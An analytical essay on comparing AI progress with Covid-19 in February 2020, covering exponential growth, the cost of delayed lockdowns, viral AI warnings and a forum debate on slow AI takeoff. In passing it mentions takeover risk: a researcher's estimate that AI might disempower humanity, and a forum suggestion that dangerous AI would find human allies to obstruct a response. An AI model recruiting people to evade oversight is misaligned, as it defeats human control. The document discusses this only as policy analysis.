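# The February 2020 pandemic analogy for society's response to AI progress

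## What happened in early 2020 and what the comparison claims

The February 2020 analogy is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is now where Covid-19 was in February 2020: growing exponentially, widely dismissed, and close to upending ordinary life. People have made the comparison since at least 2020, and it reached a mass audience in February 2026 through an essay by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer. Some of those who use it want workers to prepare for automation, some want governments to move faster, and some are thinking about share prices. They all draw on the mathematics of exponential growth and on the memory of the few weeks in which a disease that most Europeans and Americans knew only from the news emptied their schools and offices. The comparison is hard to judge without understanding both.

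### From 98 cases to lockdown

On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus an international emergency. A week earlier its emergency committee had split evenly on whether to do so, and on 14 January WHO had passed on a preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus spread from person to person. In its timeline of the outbreak, WHO (2020) counts 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China on the day of the declaration. WHO put the worldwide total that day at 7,818 confirmed cases.

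Five days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states that they had "a window of opportunity", because 99% of cases were in China and the rest of the world had only 176. On 24 February the leaders of a joint mission to China warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used. US share prices had reached a record high five days before. The warnings and case numbers were public throughout February, but the response was not in proportion to them.

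The response came in a rush in March 2020. Confirmed cases worldwide passed 100,000 on 7 March, and on 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, citing "alarming levels of inaction" among its reasons. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. Two days later, according to The Day's *Study*, a newspaper report from that spring, the country had about 2,000 confirmed cases and dozens of deaths, and New York City, Ohio and Illinois were among the places that had ordered shutdowns. The British government announced voluntary measures on 16 March, began closing schools on 20 March and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March.

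Nobody knew how many people had the virus. As late as 21 March, many WHO member states did not have enough tests, so WHO was publishing advice on testing strategy. By 4 April, confirmed cases had passed a million. A week later, every US county had closed its public schools and 88% of states had stay-at-home orders, according to the survey of state and county policies in *Effect of specific non-pharmaceutical intervention policies on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*.

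### Doubling, and where it has to stop

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Epidemics commonly begin this way because one person infects two others, each of them infects two more, and so on, as the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski explains in *Exponentially counterintuitive*. To show how this growth feels to people living through it, he describes a drop of water in Wembley Stadium that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after about 46 minutes, but only a thousandth full ten minutes before that.

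The journalist Ezra Klein applied the same arithmetic to AI in April 2024, when he introduced a New York Times podcast interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In the episode's transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he describes one case of coronavirus growing to about 1,000 cases after 30 days, a million after 60 and a billion after 90, if cases double every three days. Klein was explaining why AI developers expected so much so soon. They had noticed that AI systems become predictably more capable as they receive more computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Klein added that these are not laws but observations from a few years of data.

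His arithmetic is correct. A count that starts at N₀ and doubles every T days reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t days. If it doubles every three days, it doubles ten times in thirty days, so it grows by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, every thirty days.

Confirmed infections in the United States also doubled roughly every three days in March 2020. They rose from a few dozen to 200,000 within the month, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). That is twelve or thirteen doublings in 31 days, though some of the rise came from wider testing. Worldwide, confirmed cases grew more slowly, taking four weeks to go from 100,000 to a million, a doubling time of more than eight days.

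Klein's example becomes impossible nine days after he stops counting, because the 33rd doubling, on day 99, gives 8.6 billion cases, which is more than the number of people alive. Growth has to slow before then, and the simplest model of this is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, slows as it nears a limit, and levels off. Its equation is dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the limit. While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 and growth is practically exponential. The growth rate per case falls to half its initial value when N reaches half of K, and to zero when N reaches K.

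Here is Klein's example next to a logistic curve with the same start and a limit of 8 billion:

| Day | Doubling every three days, no limit | Logistic curve, limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 60 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 90 | 1.07 billion | 0.95 billion |
| 99 | 8.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 120 | 1.1 trillion | 7.9 billion |

On day 60 the two columns differ by fewer than 140 cases in a million. Real data are never that clean, so an observer that day could not tell which of the two curves the epidemic was following or where the limit lay.

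In 2020 the epidemic's growth rate collapsed because people stopped meeting each other, long before the virus ran short of people to infect. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that an infected person in England passed the virus to 2.8 others at the start, and to 0.68 by 16 April, a little over three weeks into lockdown. An epidemic shrinks when that number is below 1. By early December only about 8% of people in the South West of England and 22% of Londoners had ever caught the virus.

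US data show how abrupt this was. In *Metropolitan-scale COVID-19 outbreaks*, Heroy (2020) fitted growth curves to two months of case counts from 95 US metropolitan areas, ending on 25 March. An exponential curve was the best fit in 92 of them, and an excellent one. He then used those curves to predict the next five days, and most of the predictions were too high, in New York by an enormous margin. In 34 of the 92 areas, a straight line would have predicted better. Heroy thought social distancing was the likely cause.

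### Why the figures run late

A reporting lag is the delay between an event, such as an infection, and its appearance in the figures people watch. A lag that hardly matters for a slowly growing quantity matters a great deal for one that doubles every three days.

Suppose that deaths trail infections by three weeks and that one infection in 100 is fatal. (The fatality rate is realistic, since Knock and colleagues put it at 1.00% in England early in the first wave.) A town's first death then implies that about 100 people there had the virus three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, which multiplies them by 128, so about 12,800 people have the virus now. About 128 of them will die even if nobody else in the town catches it.

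England recorded its first Covid death on 5 March, 18 days before the lockdown of 23 March. If infections kept doubling every three days, they would double six more times in that period, from 12,800 to about 820,000. Growth had presumably slowed by the end, because people had begun to keep apart before lockdown, but the example illustrates how much infections can grow between a first death and a lockdown.

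These numbers depend heavily on the doubling time. At six days per doubling, three weeks contain only three and a half doublings, and one death implies about 1,100 current infections instead of 12,800. The lag also hides a lockdown's effect at first. For the first three weeks of a perfectly effective lockdown, the people who die caught the virus before it began, so the death count keeps climbing and the policy looks like a failure.

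People are poor at judging this kind of growth by instinct. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the country's case count for each of the previous five days. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Although they had seen the numbers in the news all week, they remembered the growth as close to linear. The bias shrank when the researchers reminded people, in three sentences, that cases were doubling every three days.

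### What a week cost

Infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week. Several research groups have tried to estimate the effects of delay in March 2020, and their estimates are large but don't reduce to a simple fivefold increase for each week.

The best-known British figure for deaths due to delay comes from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which published its *Module 2 Report* on government decision-making in November 2025. In her statement on the report, the chair, Baroness Hallett, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She said the evidence suggested that starting lockdown a week before 23 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

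That number is based on a model by Knock and colleagues. They simulated transmission in the community, hospitals and care homes for each region of England, and fitted the simulation to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies. In the model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths by about half, from 48,600 to 25,600. The range was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. Locking down a week later nearly tripled deaths, to 132,800. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures came earlier too.

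In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, complained that the Inquiry's executive summary said modelling had "established" the figure. Its letter, *presentation of modelling in the module 2 report*, also said that Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that the simulation brought forward the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the compulsory lockdown. So 23,000 is the estimated number of deaths that taking all these measures a week earlier would have prevented, and the share due to the lockdown order alone is unknown. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He stood by the broader finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all of the evidence and not on one model.

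Another simulation for England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also started both kinds of measure a week earlier. It estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and 34,000 fewer deaths. The drop in cases is nearly fourfold, about what starting a week earlier would produce if cases doubled every three and a half days. The study also estimated that full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

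That last result matters to the analogy at least as much as the deaths do. Hallett similarly said that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary. She criticised governments for waiting until the harshest option was the only one left. She was not arguing for lockdowns, which she said had brought ordinary childhood to a halt, delayed diagnoses of other illnesses and done lasting damage to the economy.

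Epidemiologists at Columbia University under Jeffrey Shaman used reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements to model the spread of COVID-19 across more than 3,000 US counties. They estimated how transmission fell from 15 March onwards, then modeled the same changes happening seven days earlier. In the model, this led to 36,000 fewer deaths through early May, The Day reported, about 40% of the deaths the country had reported when the study appeared. A review at Johns Hopkins University, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, noted that the study treats all control measures together, which limits conclusions about any single measure, and that its results apply mainly to dense metropolitan areas.

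A deeper difficulty with all of these estimates is that frightened people change their behaviour without orders. *Mask mandates and other lockdown policies reduced the spread of COVID-19* (2020), an article on the World Economic Forum's website, credited containment policies with roughly half of the observed change in the growth of cases and deaths, and noted that researchers had reached no consensus on what would have happened without them. A simulation that moves everything a week earlier assumes that people would have stayed at home just as readily with far fewer deaths in the news. They might have, but the estimates are best read as the value of the same response a week sooner. Perhaps no government could have got that response by giving the same orders a week sooner.

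### The argument in numbered form

The February 2020 analogy is usually a remark or an image, and people seldom spell it out. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is growing exponentially, at a steady rate.
2. Its effects at present are small, and their smallness misleads people about what is coming.
3. The interval between "negligible" and "overwhelming" is short.
4. Early action is much cheaper than late action.
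5. Therefore, act now.

For Covid in February 2020, the first four were roughly true. Growth was steady for some weeks in any one place, the early counts misled nearly everyone, and estimates of the harm from delay, though flawed, are consistently high.

The third premise does not follow from the first, although people who use the analogy often conflate them. Growing from a thousandth of some level to the full level takes ten doublings, which last a month if each takes three days and a decade if each takes a year. A decade is long enough for several elections and for many workers to retrain. The Covid story is alarming much more because of the three-day doubling time than because the growth was exponential, so the analogy depends heavily on AI's doubling time, if it has one.

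Amodei raised another problem with timing in his conversation with Klein. He said that the technology improves along a smooth exponential that is in some ways "eerily" predictable, but that it reaches the public in sudden jumps that are very hard to predict. His example was the period after GPT-3, a language model that his team at OpenAI built in 2020. The models kept improving for two years, but the public paid surprisingly little attention until ChatGPT came out. Someone who accepts his account can be confident of the first premise and still have no idea when the third will come true.

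Users of the analogy also disagree about what it means to "act" on AI. In 2020 the word had a fairly definite meaning, because everyone knew that less contact meant fewer infections. With AI, some mean that individuals should learn to use the tools and save money. Others mean that governments should build up monitoring and emergency powers, or slow AI development. For investors, acting means buying or selling. Some of these actions conflict, because a worker who learns to use AI tools adds to the growth that a government might be trying to restrain.

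## The case that AI is being dismissed as Covid was

Most of those who warned about jobs and daily life by comparing AI with Covid were people who work in AI, and most were addressing people outside the field. Their claim became bolder between 2024 and 2026. They first used the comparison to teach exponential growth, and later to advise relatives on how to prepare.

### From a lesson to a complaint

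In April 2024, Ezra Klein gave podcast listeners a hypothetical example of coronavirus cases doubling. In *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he asks whether Amodei is right and what would follow if he is, but leaves both questions open. He does not use the example to accuse the public of ignoring an emergency.

Amodei's own figures were for the computing power and money that go into the models. The models of 2024 used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018. Training a leading model cost around $100 million in early 2024, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Klein understood the developers to mean that the systems' capabilities were also growing exponentially, but neither man gave a unit for measuring them.

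Amodei explained why a system can look useless until shortly before it works. Writing a program or planning a child's birthday party can take 20 or 30 steps, and a mistake at any of them may spoil the result. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches its own errors will finish a 25-step job correctly about 47% of the time (0.97^25). At 99.9% per step, it will do so more than 97% of the time. Someone who tries it only on whole jobs sees a failure turn into a success, although each step improved by less than three percentage points.

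In a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser wrote that talk of an AI bubble reminded him of the first weeks of the pandemic. Politicians, journalists and commentators had kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility long after the case counts made it predictable. He thought people were now making two similar mistakes about AI. They notice that it can write programs but still gets things wrong, and conclude that it will never match a human, although a program-writing AI was science fiction a few years earlier. Or they chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and decide that progress has stopped.

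He wanted them to look at measurements instead, and he relied on two. The first came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every seven months, and the best models of September 2025 had passed two hours. The second was GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation covering 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own work, and experts compared a model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model nearly matched the professionals.

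Schrittwieser derived three predictions from these. By the middle of 2026, models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day. Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts across many industries. By the end of 2027, models would often outperform experts on many tasks.

The time horizon gave the comparison its first quantity that could double the way a case count does. GDPval is useful because it covers work outside software, where METR's main trend gives little information. However, it scores models against human experts, and that score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long.

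### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026, the comparison reached people with no interest in benchmarks. Matt Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. He had been giving his family and friends the "polite, cocktail-party version" of what was happening in his field, and now published the version he feared would make him sound as if he had lost his mind. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened text that Fortune carried, opens by asking readers to think back to February 2020.

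Shumer's longer opening appears on ma.tt (2026), the blog of Matt Mullenweg, a founder of the publishing software WordPress. It recalls February 2020, when the stock market was doing well, children were in school, and people were shaking hands and planning trips. Anyone who said they were stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a weird corner of the internet. About three weeks later, offices were shut and children were at home. Mullenweg wrote that Shumer's post was the one he had wanted to send to his friends, though he expected a better outcome than its tone implied.

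Shumer then writes, "I think we're in the 'this seems overblown' phase" of something much bigger than Covid. False alarms seem overblown too, so readers can't use their disbelief to judge whether this is one, though the line cleverly presents that disbelief as a sign that he is right. Shumer needs other evidence, and most of what he offers comes from his own job.

He says that he is no longer needed for the technical part of his work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to a finished product that is better than he would have made. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons, and fixes whatever falls short before it reports back. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding it and making edits. He insists that people in technology are "not making predictions" but reporting what has already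 happened to them. He says everyone else who works at a screen is next, including lawyers, accountants, doctors, writers, and customer service staff. According to him, the people who build the systems expect this to take one to five years, and some expect it to take less.

In the longer original, *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), Shumer argues that the AI companies concentrated on code because an AI that writes code can help build its successor, and that programmers' jobs changed first as a side effect. He cites OpenAI's documentation for its model GPT-5.3 Codex, according to which early versions helped debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results.

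Covid cases caused more cases, but in Klein's account nothing comparable drove AI, since companies were just paying for more computing power each year. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, AI has a feedback loop too, and the comparison with Covid is closer than in Klein's version. The speed of that loop cannot be inferred from its existence alone.

Shumer also uses METR's numbers, but less carefully than Schrittwieser did. He says the time horizon rose in a year from about ten minutes to nearly five hours, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that it doubles every seven months, or perhaps every four. These figures are inconsistent. Rising from ten minutes to five hours in a year takes almost five doublings, or one every two and a half months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been about 90 minutes a year earlier.

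Shumer's forecast uses the slower rate, a doubling every seven months. Starting from five hours, that gives about 16 hours after one year, 54 after two and 177 after three, which is roughly a working month. He therefore expects AI that can work alone for days within a year, for weeks within two and on month-long projects within three. But the time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish it much faster or fail at it half the time.

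Shumer has a better point about why people miss all this. He says most of them use free AI tools, which are more than a year behind the paid ones, or remember that ChatGPT made things up when they tried it in 2023. He agrees that those early versions were poor. A year's delay matters a great deal if METR's trend is right. With a doubling every seven months, a year-old model can handle tasks less than a third as long as current models can, and with a doubling every four months, an eighth as long. This is his nearest equivalent to the reporting lag of 2020, when deaths reflected infections from three weeks before. Unlike that lag, though, this one can be avoided with a $20-a-month subscription.

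He repeats Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He thinks AI could be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, but concedes that the effects will take some time to "ripple through the economy". He also argues that retraining will not help people as it did when factories automated and their workers could move into offices, because AI is improving at whatever an office worker might retrain for.

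Much of the essay is advice, which is mild compared with the warning. Shumer tells readers to pay for a good AI model, select the most capable version instead of the default, and give it real work, such as a whole contract or a messy spreadsheet, for an hour a day over six months. He advises them to save money and be careful about debts that depend on their present income. He also recommends leaning towards work that requires long-standing trust, physical presence or a licence, which he expects to protect them for a while but not permanently. He tells parents to stop assuming that good grades lead to a good college and then to a stable profession. He is also enthusiastic about what people can now make for themselves, including apps and books.

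Much of his advice is about getting ahead of other people. He writes that the most valuable person in the room will be the one who did three days of analysis in an hour, and he admits that this advantage disappears once everybody can do it. Social distancing early in 2020 also protected other people, whereas being the first in an office to automate a report does little for colleagues.

Matt Shumer's essay, posted on X, had 50 million views on 11 February, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). By the next morning X showed 73 million, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which calls X's metrics "not-always-reliable". X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read the essay's nearly 5,000 words was certainly much smaller.

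In interviews that week Shumer was more measured. He told TBPN Digest's interviewers that the effect of AI would depend on how fast companies deploy it and on a person's role. He said junior lawyers were at risk soon, while partners might thrive. He had written the essay with his father in mind, a lawyer a few years from retirement who hopes to leave the profession before the change arrives. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* reports him saying that even a 20% chance of his predictions coming true would be reason enough to give people time to prepare, a claim much easier to defend than the essay's confident "you're next".

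### From Altman's walk to Thanksgiving

At the start of April 2026, George Rosenfeld, who works on catastrophic risks at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wrote *A personal letter on transformative AI* to his friends and family. His best guess was that people would look back on this period as they look back on February 2020. He was franker than Shumer about how little had happened so far. He wrote that, as of March 2026, AI had not transformed the world or automated many jobs, and that he did not yet find it very useful for his own work, but he thought the trend mattered more.

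Rosenfeld's second example of fast growth is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which went from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion a year later and $9 billion at the end of 2025. That is close to tenfold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. When Coefficient Giving published the letter about six weeks after he wrote it, an introductory note gave the latest reported figure as $45 billion. He considers revenue in some ways a more trustworthy sign of real-world impact than test scores, and it at least shows that customers are paying. He concedes that other technologies have had explosive early growth without changing civilisation, and that the investment could be a bubble.

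At an OpenAI event on 6 April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a story about February 2020 (OpenAI, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, transcript, 2026). In late January or early February of that year, OpenAI's researchers became obsessed with the virus. They watched the numbers every day, planned to work from home, and put copper on some door handles, and he recalls an article that mocked them for it. Altman expected a shutdown, so one cold night he took a last long walk through San Francisco. Through the windows of bars and restaurants he saw people breathing in each other's faces. He was wearing a mask, and so was one other man, who nodded to him.

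Altman said he had not felt anything like February 2020 so acutely until now. He suggested that working on exponentials helps people understand them, which would explain why his researchers had seen the pandemic coming. But their correct prediction about Covid is weak evidence that they are right about AI, their own product.

Schrittwieser and Shumer worry about where AI progress is heading, whereas Altman said that "the change has already happened", because models had reached a certain level and society had not yet absorbed it. On this account, the upheaval would come even if progress stopped tomorrow, just as deaths kept rising after lockdown among people who had already caught the virus. The parallel is imperfect, because a model changes a workplace only when people there use it, whereas an infection progresses on its own.

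Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might be wrong or might "hit some wall", but he expected extremely capable models quite soon. Unlike Shumer, who had asked individuals to get to work, Altman asked for a discussion. He spoke early because he thought the public and its leaders make better decisions when they have had longer to debate them.

Covid was still the reference point in November 2026, but more as a measure of how disruptive AI could be. On Thanksgiving Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, published a letter to his family on X. He wrote that unless developers deliberately slow down, there is about a 50% chance that AI will destroy or disempower humanity before the end of 2030. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his warning that the coming year could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". Punjabi Jagran's *ਏਆਈ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ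 ਬੇਕਾਬੂ!* (2026) referred to a crisis bigger than Covid in its headline and reported that the post had about 809,000 views within a day or so.

In that line Jurkovic uses the pandemic as a measure of size, not as an example of a curve that people dismissed, so it is not strictly the February 2020 analogy. He does recommend keeping two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking fails. Jurkovic is a researcher at the organisation whose graph Shumer relied on, and he gave this advice nine months after Shumer's opening paragraph used a stockpiler as an example of what used to look like an overreaction.

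### Three claims that travel together

These warnings combine three claims: AI capability is growing exponentially, most people do not know it, and daily life will soon change. Each claim needs separate evidence, but the analogy makes it easy to infer one from another because the equivalent claims about Covid were all true in February 2020.

The growth in AI capability is the best-supported part of the argument, because METR has measured it for years. Rosenfeld acknowledges that METR's test tasks come mostly from software engineering, where AI is strongest. Tasks that take a person 12 hours or more are also expensive to create and time, so METR is running short of tasks that the best models cannot do. The measurements are therefore weakest for the most capable models, which matter most to the argument.

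The writers offer mainly impressions as evidence of public ignorance. Shumer describes a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons why AI will not work at his firm, and Altman recalls a feeling he had on a walk. Some of their own evidence suggests the opposite. Shumer mentions that software companies had just lost $1 trillion of market value in a week because investors were frightened of AI. In February 2020, by contrast, US shares reached a record high. Rosenfeld says that most economists and policymakers do not take the prospect of near-total automation seriously. But an economist who has studied METR's graph and expects companies to adopt AI slowly knows about the trend and disagrees about what it will lead to. Explaining exponential growth to her again will not change her mind.

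The claim about daily life is the weakest. Rosenfeld himself notes that AI has kept improving on tests but has not yet had a huge effect on the world. That fits Amodei's remark to Klein that the technology improves smoothly but reaches the public in jumps that are very hard to predict.

### The argument at its strongest

A careful defender could drop Shumer's certainty, borrow the best parts of each version and argue as follows:

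1. The length of software task that the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently perhaps every four. METR measured this.
2. The doubling will continue for at least a few more years. This is an extrapolation from the same measurements. Past bets against AI have often failed, and AI now helps to build AI.
3. Other work at a computer will follow software. Here the argument rests largely on personal experience, Shumer's and that of a law firm's managing partner he quotes, with GDPval as measured support.
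4. People will put the capability to use soon after it arrives. The evidence is what tech workers report about their own jobs, together with the measured growth in revenue.
5. Most people have not noticed and will not prepare unless someone tells them. This is an impression.
6. Preparing early costs little compared with the harm to people who are unprepared. This is a judgement, and it depends on what the preparation is.

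The argument relies most on the step from software to other work, which has the least evidence behind it. Shumer treats programmers as the first to experience what everyone else will, but they may be a special case. Klein suggested this to Amodei in 2024, noting that code gives quick feedback because it either runs or does not, while nobody can test a birthday party in advance. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that act in the real world or depend on human preferences. He expected the others to lag only briefly, and compared the gap to the difference between what happens in one to two years and what happens in three to four. Programmers' experience is therefore decent evidence of how other jobs will change, but poor evidence of when.

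Shumer's remark about a 20% chance partly repairs the argument, because preparation that takes little money or effort can be worthwhile even if the premises are unlikely. Six months of his programme costs $120 and takes about 180 hours, more than four full working weeks. That is reasonable for someone whose job is at risk and who might find the tool useful anyway. The same reasoning applies to an emergency fund or Jurkovic's two weeks of food.

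This argument does not support everything people want to do because of the analogy. Rosenfeld thinks a sensible world would be coordinating to slow AI down, and he acknowledges that with every year of delay, people could die of diseases AI might have cured. A one-in-five chance may be enough to justify opening a savings account but not slowing AI down.

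## The case that governments will be late again

An older version of the comparison is mainly about institutions. It assumes only that governments will get fair warning of a danger and waste it, as most did in 2020, and doesn't depend on AI having a doubling time. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made this argument in mid-2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post she labelled "fairly speculative".

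Krakovna questioned whether society would use the extra time that a slow AI takeoff would give it. Takeoff is the arrival of very capable AI. A fast takeoff happens within months or less, while a slow one takes years and has large economic effects on the way. She used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual pace, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. In theory, the extra time would let society learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argued that Covid had offered all three chances and that most institutions had not taken them.

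### Three wasted chances

In a slow takeoff, people would live with less advanced AI first and could learn from its failures. Krakovna compared this with earlier epidemics such as the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease. Countries learned some useful lessons from SARS but did not adapt them to COVID-19, which behaved differently. For example, people without symptoms could spread it. General AI might similarly differ from earlier systems, and safeguards that worked on those systems might then fail.

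In 2020, Western countries had at least a month of clear warning while the epidemic spread in China, and experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years. Some governments used the time well, but most neither stocked up on protective equipment nor built up testing. These precautions were cheap, and the danger was widely recognised and easy to picture. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for general AI, where the danger is less tangible and less well understood.

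Agreement about the danger also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before most people agreed. They risked looking hysterical, while people who dismissed the danger looked prudent. Krakovna likewise expected people to dismiss each AI advance as not real AI and to reach no consensus until general AI had arrived.

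She concluded that it is not clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless more competent institutions are in place by then. She hoped that rapid change might replace weak institutions with better ones, but it might also break the old ones before anyone had built replacements.

One pandemic is a small sample, and governments handled it differently, which complicates the lesson. A country that handled Covid well protected its own people even if its neighbours did badly. If the danger from AI comes from a system that one careless developer builds, good government at home protects people much less, and the analogy is too optimistic. But almost every government had to respond to the virus, while only a few countries have companies that build the most capable AI, so far fewer institutions have to respond well.

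### The replies

Krakovna's post drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, agreed that the Covid response was worse than it could have been, but listed several ways AI differs from Covid.

Most institutions acted on Covid within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. Shah assumed that this was too slow for Covid but thought it more than fast enough for AI, because a slow takeoff would leave several years for the important decisions. Growth rates support his view. A virus that doubles every three days doubles twenty times in two months, while AI's time horizon, at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured, would complete less than a third of one doubling. But Shah doubted that AI would put governments into the crisis mode that made them decide quickly on Covid. Without an emergency, they may take much longer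 than two months.

Another difference was that people who work on AI safety hope to prevent the deployment of any dangerous system by learning from the failures of weaker ones, whereas societies can only limit the damage from a new disease once it is spreading. Krakovna answered that people can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by making laboratories safer. Shah replied that this would make pandemics rarer without eliminating them. He thought the fair comparison was with what the world did about pandemics before Covid, and he did not know whether that was too little given what people knew then.

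Shah's remaining point was that Covid raised many new problems, such as masks running short everywhere at once, while the causes of AI misbehaviour would stay much the same as systems became more powerful. Another participant objected that governments had failed at simple problems they already understood, and Krakovna said that anyone could have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment. Shah conceded that the world had failed even at known problems, so novelty could not explain the failure, but he kept his points about time and prevention.

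Shah also noted that humanity had cut Covid deaths to a fraction of what they could have been. By the same reasoning, someone who predicts failure on AI from the failures of 2020 should expect people to prevent the worst outcomes and suffer some lesser ones. Shah did not accept this reasoning himself and offered it only as an answer to those who argue from civilisation's failures. It works if AI does harm by degrees, as a disease does, but offers little reassurance if the harm is a permanent loss of control over AI, which people either prevent or do not.

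Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought Covid was more like a fast takeoff than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to. The virus appeared suddenly after causing no trouble, as a powerful AI would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI's abilities would grow gradually all over the world. Barnett expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas it took months of careful data analysis to establish that Covid was worse than seasonal flu.

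Krakovna replied that she had started with a "medium" takeoff, lasting months, but later decided that the slow one fitted better. She said the scramble of 2020 is a better guide to a medium takeoff than to a slow one, which is more like the world's poor readiness before 2020. She accepted that advanced AI would have obvious economic effects but doubted that people would draw the right conclusion from them. Someone with a household robot might say the worries are overblown because the robot shows no sign of trying to take over the world. But she told Barnett that she was not very confident in the analogy.

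Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct an effective response. He thought better institutions would then require large reforms to democratic politics, and that someone would already have made any easy fixes. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is very hard. She suggested that in a slow takeoff, powerful but not fully general AI might help, though she could not say how well. Covid had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly.

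In a later review, written after the Omicron variant had appeared, Krakovna still endorsed the post and added examples. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew by then that timely lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain imposed travel bans against Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. She also noted that governments generally responded faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better with practice, at least with familiar kinds of warnings, and that smaller AI disasters might prepare them for larger ones. But the travel bans show that speed is not enough, since even a quick ban achieves little once the virus is inside the country.

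### Poor planning, strong reaction

Sammy Martin drew a different lesson in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020). An X-risk, or existential risk, threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Martin agreed that governments had planned badly but pointed out that pessimists, including himself, had been wrong about what came next. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai had predicted that 190 to 760 million people would die. By the time Martin wrote, the forecasters at Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but people obeyed it better than expected.

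Martin called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". People and governments react to immediate danger more strongly than pessimists expect, although they still plan badly and cannot keep up the effort once the threat recedes. Whether they react in time depends on the threat. Martin argued that the same late response would have worked perfectly if each infected person had passed the virus to only 1.5 or 2 others, and would have been hopeless if the number had been 8. (Knock and colleagues estimated the actual number at 2.8 for England.) Martin imagined a slow AI takeoff in which people ignore a small group of worried researchers for a couple of years, then suddenly panic and ban AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

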